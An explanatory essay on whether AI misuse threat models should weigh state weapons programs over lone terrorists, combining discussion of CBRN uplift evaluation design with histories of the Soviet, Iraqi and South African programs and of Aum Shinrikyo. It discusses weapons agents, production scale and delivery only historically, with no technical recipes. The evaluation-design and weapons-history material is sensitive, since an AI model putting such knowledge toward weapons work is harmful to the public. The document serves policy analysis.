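# State Weapons Programs and the Terrorist-Centred Model of AI Misuse

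## What is the dispute about states and terrorists in AI misuse?

The terrorist-centred model of AI misuse, common in AI safety work, assumes that anyone who uses an AI system to help make a biological or chemical weapon will most likely be a lone attacker or a small terrorist group. AI companies and many outside researchers design many of their safety tests around this assumption. Critics respond that governments ran the largest biological and chemical weapons programs in history. They point mainly to Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's nominally civilian network of biological weapons institutes, to Iraq's program under Saddam Hussein, and to Project Coast in apartheid South Africa. They argue that planning only for terrorists leaves out the actors with the longest record of developing these weapons.

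The dispute has become more pressing because AI systems can now give competent advice on laboratory work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, these systems match or beat specialists on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. In September 2026, according to Nathan Paxton's *Trump-Xi Summit* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support bioweapons development, and Google reported on a user who had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

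### Threat models and the attacker they assume

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, how, with what resources and with what result. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that saying with confidence whether an AI system raises biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust method for testing it.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks threat models of biological misuse into four choices: the attacker, the agent, how the attacker gets the agent, and how harm follows. The harm can come from a planned attack, an accidental leak, or a threat that the weapon's owner never carries out. The least capable attackers are one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, a basic set-up at home and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. The most capable are a world-class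 team, probably tied to a state, with state-of-the-art facilities and $100 million to $10 billion. Righetti then analyses only one of the many possible scenarios, a lone attacker who engineers a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves misuse by states for separate study.

The kind of attacker a developer plans for affects how it tests its models. Zhang (2026) gives a technical example in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A tester checking whether a model can complete a dangerous task might allow it five attempts, or a hundred, and count a single success as a pass. A hundred attempts take more time and money, so by choosing a number the tester makes an assumption about the attacker's budget, perhaps without noticing.

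Recruitment for human trials shows the same assumption more clearly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some with an AI model and some without. For the biological scenarios, volunteers needed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, but anyone who had completed a biology degree was considered overqualified. Gupta and colleagues explain that this rule follows companies' safety frameworks, which largely require test users to be non-experts. But a trial with that rule cannot measure what a trained biologist would gain from the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise treats significant help to non-experts as the important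 scenario in its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

The assumed attacker also affects how hard a company should work to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's safety policy of September 2025, in which DeepMind reasons that the people likely to gain most from AI help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of cybercrime syndicates or malicious insiders. That inference holds for a lone attacker, but anyone who assumed the attacker was a foreign intelligence service would have to redo the reasoning.

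### States, lone attackers and uplift

A state program is an organised weapons effort that a government runs or pays for, openly or in secret. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's direction. The smallest kind is the lone attacker, which Righetti defines as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", fits this definition, but Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction, does not because more than five of its members worked on them.

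These categories are defined by who gives the orders, so an attacker's skill or budget may not show which one they belong to. Righetti counts Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of posting the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, as a lone attacker, even though he was an expert at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Budgets overlap too. Righetti cites estimates of about $60 million for Aum's weapons work, about $30 million for South Africa's biological program and $35 billion for the Soviet one. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Aum's covers every kind of weapon it pursued, but they suggest that a state program is not always the bigger one.

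Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group an AI model and another group internet search, then comparing their work. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were roughly four times more accurate on biosecurity tasks than novices with only search.

Uplift is measured against what the same actor could do without AI. A government laboratory without AI still has specialists, equipment and unpublished results that a novice with a search engine lacks, so one model could give them quite different amounts of uplift, and on different tasks. Gupta and colleagues define uplift more narrowly, as the increase in a non-expert's ability relative to public tools. By that definition, a weapons scientist who works twice as fast with AI has received no uplift. That definition is reasonable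 in a study of novices, but a comparison of states with terrorists needs the wider one.

Understanding the dispute also requires distinguishing novice uplift, which goes to people with little relevant training, from expert uplift, which goes to trained specialists. Experts in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly separated risk from diffusion, where dangerous abilities spread to more actors, from risk from amplification, where specialised biological AI tools increase the most that sophisticated actors can do. Novices and experts correspond only roughly to terrorists and states. Righetti's lone attackers include small groups of people with doctorates, so evidence that AI helps experts applies to them as well as to governments.

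### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and the law

Chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve agents like sarin, harm people through the toxic effects of a substance on the body. Biological weapons use a living organism, a virus or a toxin of biological origin to cause disease or death. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, adds that a biological agent becomes a weapon only when combined with a means of spreading it to the target population.

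Some biological agents, such as smallpox, pass from person to person. Others, such as anthrax, generally infect only the people the release reaches. This difference matters a great deal when comparing states with lone attackers. With a chemical or anthrax, the number of victims depends heavily on how much an attacker can produce and disperse, which tends to favour organisations with factories and staff. A contagious agent multiplies by itself. Walsh notes that even a small laboratory mistake with one could have large-scale consequences, which is not true of a chemical.

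Righetti separates the two kinds of biological agent for this reason. Righetti defines an epidemic as an event in which a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This definition excludes the 2001 anthrax letters, and anthrax attacks need their own analysis. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object to the field's focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and want separate AI safety tests for the different weapons.

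Three treaties restrict what states may do with these weapons:

- The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in international armed conflict. It does not stop a country from making or keeping them.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, though it provides for no routine inspections.
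- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also obliges members to destroy any they hold and to admit inspectors.

These treaties bind governments. A separate instrument, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, addresses terrorists. Walsh explains that it requires every state to prevent the spread of biological weapons to non-state groups.

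The BWC allows medical and defensive work, much of which is dual-use research, meaning that its results can also be used for weapons. Paxton believes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. An outsider may therefore struggle to tell whether a given laboratory belongs to a weapons program, which makes such programs harder to count.

### Reference classes and base rates

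Much of the dispute rests on history, so how past cases are counted matters. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the likelihood or size of a future event. A base rate is how often that kind of event occurred in the class.

Wikipedia's *Reference class problem* illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who wonders how likely her plane is to crash. She could look up the record of all airliners, of this model, or of this airline over the past ten years. Suppose, to use invented figures, that airliners in general crash once in every 5 million flights, this model once in every 10 million, and this airline's planes once in every 2 million. Her flight belongs to all three classes and all three rates are correct, but the highest is five times the lowest. More careful counting won't tell her which rate to use, because the choice depends on what she thinks makes planes crash.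 If she thinks design matters most, she should use the rate for the model, and if she thinks maintenance does, the rate for the airline.

Anyone who estimates the risk of an AI-assisted attack has the same problem, with far fewer cases to go on. The reference class might be attacks by individuals, attacks by organised groups such as Aum, or the weapons programs of governments. A researcher can count terrorist attacks one at a time, but a government program may last for decades without using its weapons, so it may make more sense to count events per program per year. The researcher then has to decide whether a use in war, a leak or a threat counts as an event. An event without precedent has no direct base rate, so Righetti had to borrow reference classes from other fields to estimate the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

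### The criticism in four claims

"AI misuse models should worry more about states" sounds like one complaint. It contains at least four claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. States have done or threatened more harm with biological and chemical weapons than non-state actors have.
2. The threat models that guide AI safety work leave states out.
3. AI helps a state program at least as much as it helps a lone attacker.
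4. Developers and governments would act differently if they included states.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. States could have a much worse record than terrorists even if AI added nothing to what a well-funded program can already do. Companies could have left states out of their threat models for a good reason. And if the best safeguards against a terrorist were also the best available against a government, adding states to the model would change very little in practice.

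The claim about how much AI helps each side is probably the hardest to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the data are often classified, particularly on how states use AI, and that researchers who run realistic weapons trials risk violating national security laws or the BWC. The historical claim is easier to check because much of the record is now public. Each of the four claims needs its own test, and it makes sense to start with what the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs did.

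## What did the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs do?

The three programs had little in common except government funding, so arguments from "the record of states" combine very different cases. The Soviet Union had the largest known biological weapons program, and built most of it after promising not to have one. Iraq used chemical weapons in war, and later filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents that it never used. South Africa's Project Coast was far smaller, and its best-documented interest was in killing or disabling particular people.

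### Biopreparat and the Soviet program

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in 1928. By the late 1960s the work had stalled, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made the program redundant. Soviet biology was also still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who later published a memoir, claimed that the military command considered closing the program.

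A funding pitch helped revive the Soviet program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology, where the Soviet Union had fallen far behind. Zilinskas thinks he got it by warning that the Pentagon would soon use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Ovchinnikov is quoted as complaining that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win over the leadership.

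The decision came while the Soviet Union was negotiating the BWC. The United States had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain had proposed a treaty to ban them. American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text and removed two British provisions, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the order for a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Most of the growth came after the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

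Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. KGB officers occasionally told weapons scientists so in briefings, and the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American program continued. Leitenberg calls this deception incomprehensibly foolish, but he found no trace of it in the Central Committee papers he has seen and doubts that it changed the decision.

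Biopreparat, the new part of the program, had a civilian cover, and about 15% of its work was civilian, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health ran the rest of the program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were standby plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

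By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The stockpile only ever contained conventional strains, because the genetic engineering that Ovchinnikov had promised produced strains that were ready only as the program was starting to collapse.

### What the staff knew

Biopreparat used layers of cover stories to control what its staff knew. It told most employees and the local population that an institute did civilian research, and it told people with some clearance that the work was defensive. Only those with the highest level, called F clearance, officially knew that they were developing weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had F clearance.

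It is hard to say how many of the others guessed. Domaradskij thought that anyone old enough to work there must have understood. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the BWC, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Former Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. Pravda, the party newspaper, had reported that the treaty was in force but did not print the articles that contain the ban. People in this position have an obvious reason to remember knowing little, so I treat their accounts with some caution.

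The program was very large, but it ran with very few people officially knowing what it was for, even in the leadership. According to the CISSM slides, only four members of the leadership knew everything, and in 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had to look for information before he could answer his American counterpart.

### Which claims rest on defectors

Soviet military files on the program remain closed, and Zilinskas notes that the officers who ran it have either denied that it existed or called it defensive. Most public knowledge therefore comes from former Biopreparat staff, especially two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, left for Britain in the autumn of 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, arrived in the United States in 1992.

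Leitenberg could check part of their story against Central Committee papers that came to light in 2006. They show that the Politburo discussed the program from November 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and planned to destroy the stockpiles while keeping everything else. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev that by 1985 the military had 12 biological "recipes" and the means to use them. The papers are enough to show that the Soviet Union ran a large illegal program, even without the defectors' testimony.

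The size of the Soviet program is less certain, because the most widely repeated staff figures come from Alibek and vary. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that more than 60,000 people took part in the whole program. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, published the same year in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes to Alibek a total of about 70,000 and puts Biopreparat's staff at 40,000, of whom some 9,000 were scientists and engineers. Alibek's total covers everyone involved "to varying degrees", which could include many people who never handled a pathogen.

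The stockpile figures have the same weakness. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Leitenberg's summary of the program gives tonnages for what the standby plants could have produced, but not for what the military held.

Other researchers have rejected two of Alibek's claims outright. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that officers at a 1988 meeting asked him to help arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, and that he later heard New York and Chicago named as targets. Leitenberg replies in his slides that Alibek never mentioned this in his American debriefings and that US intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Work on it had begun in the 1970s and stalled. But Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's defence intelligence staff, seems to have accepted the missile claim in his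 Frontline television interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*.

The disagreement affects which countries the weapons threatened. Without the missile, the Soviet military had only bombs and spray tanks carried by aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the weapons must have been meant for Europe and China, though he has found no plan for using them.

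Alibek also concluded that Soviet forces had probably used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops in 1942. The slides call this claim spurious. If they are right, there is no established case of the Soviet Union using a biological weapon in war.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

The program's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens. In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million near the Urals, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented the official version in detail. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to intestinal anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent years asking to investigate, was among the Americans who found their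 account plausible but wanted more evidence.

Meselson was able to investigate the outbreak in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relies on other sources: a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. From these the team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

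They then mapped where patients had been during the day in the first week of April, using the 66 of 77 cases for which they had enough information. Sixty of the 66 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Further out along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away. A plume of spores carried by the wind would explain this pattern, whereas bad meat would not.

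The cases of five army reservists helped establish the date. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April, so they could not have breathed in the spores there any earlier. Between that morning and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

Meselson and colleagues think the government's list may include most or all of the people who died. Alibek and Handelman put the toll at 105, based on the word of one scientist who worked at the site. They also date the release to Friday 30 March and suggest that the KGB altered medical records to hide this. But falsified medical records would not change the day the reservists' classes began, which counts against a 30 March release. Alibek and Handelman say the release happened because one shift removed a clogged air filter and the next started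 the machinery without it, an account that also comes from conversations with colleagues.

Nobody attacked Sverdlovsk, so a count of attacks alone would leave these deaths out.

### Iraq's chemical weapons

Iraq's chemical and biological programs have separate histories, and it is easy to run them together. Iraq used its chemical weapons for years.

Iraqi forces began using chemical weapons against Iran on a significant scale in 1983, three years after Iraq started the war. They relied on mustard at first and then added nerve agents, which no army had used in battle before. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984 and again in later years. Iraq faced little consequence, even though it had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iraq fired these weapons almost as soon as it made them, because they were dangerous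 to store and move.

Estimates of the number of Iranians killed by Iraqi chemical weapons range from about 5,000 to about 20,000. Tens of thousands more survived with injuries, many of them permanent. Mustard gas can damage the lungs for decades, so the death toll depends partly on whether late deaths are included.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with poison gas. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken the town, which is in the Kurdish part of Iraq. Most of the victims were civilians. The usual estimate is 5,000 dead and 7,000 to 10,000 injured. A Kurdish researcher collected the names of about 3,200 of the dead, a sensible lower figure. American officials suggested at the time that Iran shared the blame, but later evidence pointed firmly to Iraq. In 2010 an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the campaign against the Kurds, to death for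 the attack. Iraqi forces also gassed dozens of Kurdish villages in 1987 and 1988.

### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq's biological program was much smaller, and nobody has shown that its weapons killed anyone. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Security Council demanded ratification after the Gulf War.

The Council also created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. United Nations (2006) describes it as the first international inspection regime with that kind of authority, and says its rights of access were unprecedented. Iraq still hid the biological program's purpose from UNSCOM for four years. Iraq passed off its main biological weapons factory, al-Hakam, as a plant that made protein for animal feed. Tucker notes that Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin there on a large scale before the war.

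*'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* reported that in June 1995 UNSCOM understood most of Iraq's past chemical and missile work but still had no credible account of its biological work. Within weeks Iraq admitted to an offensive biological program but denied having filled any weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released many documents and changed its account again.

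By October the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, had reported that Iraq filled bombs and long-range missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them ready for use, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. Iraq declared 25 warheads and about 160 bombs. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that the program was "comprehensive and well-advanced" and ran from research to deployment.

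Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers for years, but it held these weapons back in 1991. The most common explanation is deterrence. On 9 January 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Aziz and others later said they had understood this as a nuclear threat. This explanation is reasonable, but President George H. W. Bush had also threatened retaliation if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq set fire to them anyway.

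Saddam may instead have been saving the weapons for a threat to his own survival, which never came because the coalition didn't march on Baghdad. He told an FBI interrogator much the same in 2004, saying that Iraq had not used such weapons in 1991 because its sovereignty was not at stake. Iraqi officials also told inspectors that commanders had standing authority to fire if Baghdad came under nuclear attack.

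The weapons were also few, new and fairly crude, so commanders may have doubted that they would achieve much. These explanations could all be true. If the first two are right, Iraq treated its biological weapons as a last resort, which it had not done with mustard and nerve agents a few years earlier.

### Project Coast

South Africa's military set up Project Coast in 1981, while it was fighting in Angola and facing growing resistance to apartheid at home. Wouter Basson, an army doctor and cardiologist then about 30, ran the project. Like the Soviet Union, South Africa was a full member of the BWC, which it had ratified in 1975.

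*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) is the fullest account of the South African program. It draws on evidence from Basson's criminal trial, interviews and other documents. The program worked through front companies. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories the biological work, while other companies handled money and protective equipment. Using front companies hid the military's role and made it easier to buy equipment abroad. It also made the spending very hard to supervise, and fraud later became a large part of the case against Basson.

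Delta G made tear gas and large amounts of two illegal recreational drugs, methaqualone and MDMA. Officially, the aim was to find something to incapacitate or calm a crowd. Roodeplaat's work had more to do with assassination. In 1998 South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, examined the laboratory's 1989 list of poisoned food, drink and cigarettes supplied to security operatives. Scientists also told the commission about research into reducing the fertility of black South Africans, though it never produced anything usable.

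At least one poisoning led to convictions. In 1989 security police put poison on the clothes of Frank Chikane, a church leader and opponent of apartheid, who nearly died. Adriaan Vlok, the former police minister, pleaded guilty to attempted murder in 2007.

The prosecutors' most serious allegation was that soldiers had drugged about 200 captured members of SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, and thrown them from aircraft into the sea. Johan Theron, a former special forces officer, testified that he had taken part in such killings and that Basson had supplied drugs for them, which Basson denied.

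Basson's trial opened in October 1999. Early on, Judge Willie Hartzenberg threw out several charges of conspiracy to murder people outside South Africa, including the one about the SWAPO prisoners. His reasons included an amnesty granted in Namibia in 1989. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of every remaining charge, which ranged from murder to fraud and drug trafficking. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that Hartzenberg was wrong to dismiss the conspiracy charges, but prosecutors never brought them again.

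The verdict means that the state failed to prove Basson guilty of the charges that went to judgment. It doesn't show that Project Coast was purely defensive, and it doesn't settle whether soldiers killed the prisoners, because no court reached a verdict on that charge. In 2013 a medical disciplinary panel found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct over his work on the program, but a court later set the proceedings aside because of concerns about bias on the panel.

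### What outsiders knew

Davis says that by the mid to late 1980s, before Pasechnik defected, British analysts firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, and they knew "quite a lot of the bones". But many academics were sceptical, and the evidence about Sverdlovsk was still open to argument. His account complicates the common claim that Western governments missed the program until the defection.

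The analysts lacked proof and a sense of scale. FAS reports that Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Davis remembers his heart sinking when he read the first message about the debriefing, because it showed that much of the program was strategic, meaning its weapons could decide a whole war.

The Soviet program continued for some time after it was exposed. Britain and the United States protested privately in the spring of 1990. Over the next year or so, by Leitenberg's count, their leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed.

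In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. At one of them Davis asked for a light inside a dark steel chamber, and his hosts told him the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and would not let go. The inside of the door was badly dented, which suggested explosive tests, but the hosts blamed a workman with a hammer. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, and Alibek arrived in the United States later that year with a much fuller description. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

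In Iraq's case, American intelligence agencies overestimated the weapons programs. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that most parts of its biological program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. After the invasion of March 2003, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found chemical munitions left over from before 1991, but no militarily significant stockpile and no active weapons production. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and given up its biological program in the mid-1990s.

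Iraq's own conduct made the error easier to make. It had lied about its biological program until 1995, and a panel of experts called the supposedly complete declaration it submitted in September 1997 "incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed" (United Nations, 1998). UNSCOM's last major report, in January 1999, listed materials that Iraq could not account for, and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, used that list as a starting point when inspections resumed in November 2002. Analysts in Washington and London mostly assumed that the gaps meant hidden weapons, though Iraq could also have destroyed materials in secret and kept poor records.

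Some later evidence supported Iraq's claim to have disposed of anthrax at a dump site. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that anthrax from the site matched both the strain Iraq had declared and samples from its bombs. A few outsiders had also come closer to the truth before the war. The Washington Institute, for example, thought Iraq could still produce chemical and biological weapons but was probably not stockpiling them.

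A defector also contributed to this failure. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories, and his story became central to the American assessment. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. Pasechnik had told the truth about a program larger than Western analysts had imagined, so the agencies had good reason to listen to someone like Curveball, but they were much less able to check his claims.

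Foreign governments knew more about South Africa's program than the public did. By April 1994, Britain and the United States had learned enough about Project Coast to protest to President F. W. de Klerk, weeks before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power. Much of the documentary record surfaced only because of a drugs case. In January 1997, police arrested Basson in Pretoria on suspicion of selling MDMA, then found trunks full of Project Coast documents at the home of one of his associates.

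## Have states done more harm with these weapons than terrorists?

States have killed far more people with chemical and biological weapons than non-state actors have. Terrorists and cults have killed a few dozen people with them since 1980. Iraq killed thousands in the 1980s alone, and Japan may have killed hundreds of thousands in China before 1945. But most of the gap comes from chemical weapons and wartime Japan. Since the BWC came into force in 1975, deliberate biological attacks by either states or non-state actors have caused few proven deaths.

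### The main non-state cases

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, caught salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune of several thousand people nearby, had contaminated the salad bars. They hoped to make enough voters ill to swing a county election, but the plan failed. Forty-five people went to hospital, and nobody died.

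Health officials first blamed unhygienic restaurant staff. A year later, after the commune's leaders had fallen out, Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides of the poisoning, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's medical laboratory. Without that quarrel, the outbreak might still be considered an accident, so there may be other small attacks that nobody has recognised.

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and talent. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Peter Bergen's 2026 review of the history of terrorists and these weapons in *CTC Sentinel*, a West Point journal. It recruited some of Japan's best students. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological program the most extensive yet discovered among non-state actors.

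That program killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. In the first half of the 1990s the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but the anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Aum's leaders were also easily distracted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes their interest in plasma guns that could atomise people, giant mirrors in space, and earthquake machines. Several members went to Serbia to research earthquake machines in Nikola Tesla's archive. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium.

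Aum ran the best-funded terrorist weapons program on record, and its chemical weapons killed a little over twenty people. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule against the cult in a land dispute. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13. More than 5,000 people sought medical help, though many were frightened rather than poisoned. Aum also murdered a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX.

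Some of what people repeat about Aum is poorly sourced. In *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, Scheu and Bleek looked into the story that the cult bought two remote-controlled helicopters to deliver chemical weapons, and found writers citing one another in circles. They suspect the problem is common. The deaths are much better documented than the cult's plans because Japanese courts tried the people responsible.

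The next well-known case, the anthrax letters of 2001, is harder to classify. That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The letters contained Islamist slogans, and Bergen thinks they strongly influenced how President George W. Bush saw the threat after 11 September. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, the Army biodefence researcher. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel reported in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

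If the FBI is right, Ivins acted without orders, which makes him a non-state actor. But a government had trained him, paid him and given him access to the laboratory and the anthrax. He hardly fits the picture of the lone attacker as a novice asking a chatbot for help.

The Islamic State is hard to classify as either a terrorist group or a state, because it governed territory for a few years. At its height it ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, and it had about 30,000 fighters. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network that made them, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not.

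The Islamic State went on to use chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, and made mustard gas at relatively low concentrations between 2015 and 2017. It had inherited some expertise from Saddam Hussein's weapons program. One of its engineers, Abu Malik, had worked at Saddam's main chemical weapons plant before an American air strike killed him in January 2015. The group's chemical attacks have no settled death toll, but few people are known to have died from the chemicals themselves. They include a small child in the Iraqi town of Taza in 2016, where hundreds of other people needed treatment.

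### The predictions made after 2001

Bergen mainly describes how badly officials overestimated the threat of terrorists using these weapons. After the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. American officials learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden claimed he already had the fissile material, which was almost certainly untrue. The Bush administration then invaded Iraq, partly out of fear that Saddam Hussein might give weapons to al-Qaeda. Some of Saddam's former officials later joined forces with al-Qaeda in Iraq, so the invasion helped create the alliance it was supposed to prevent.

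Ricin, a poison from castor beans, has a similar history. Bergen lists an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor whom Indian police arrested in Gujarat in 2025. None of them used it. The most famous ricin victim is Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector who died in London in 1978, and his killers almost certainly worked for the KGB or an allied service.

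Experts outside government were worried too. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey, run for the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. It's hard to say whether they were wrong, because al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs were chemical attacks within the five years but were hardly what most people feared in 2005.

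Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, takes the threat more seriously than Bergen does. American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories where al-Qaeda had begun work on chemical and biological agents, along with videotapes of experiments. Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. In June 2025, a senior figure in the group's Yemeni branch said it was preparing something larger than the 11 September attacks. Harmouch argues that new safe havens, weaker American intelligence and the spread of dual-use technology are now removing the practical obstacles. The laboratories are good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders meant what they said, but much weaker evidence of ability, since the group had a sanctuary and several years to work, and produced nothing it could use.

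Terrorists also have easier ways to kill. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity specialists told Olvera that nobody can time or aim a virus, and that a bomb or a gun is cheaper, quicker and more predictable for almost any practical goal.

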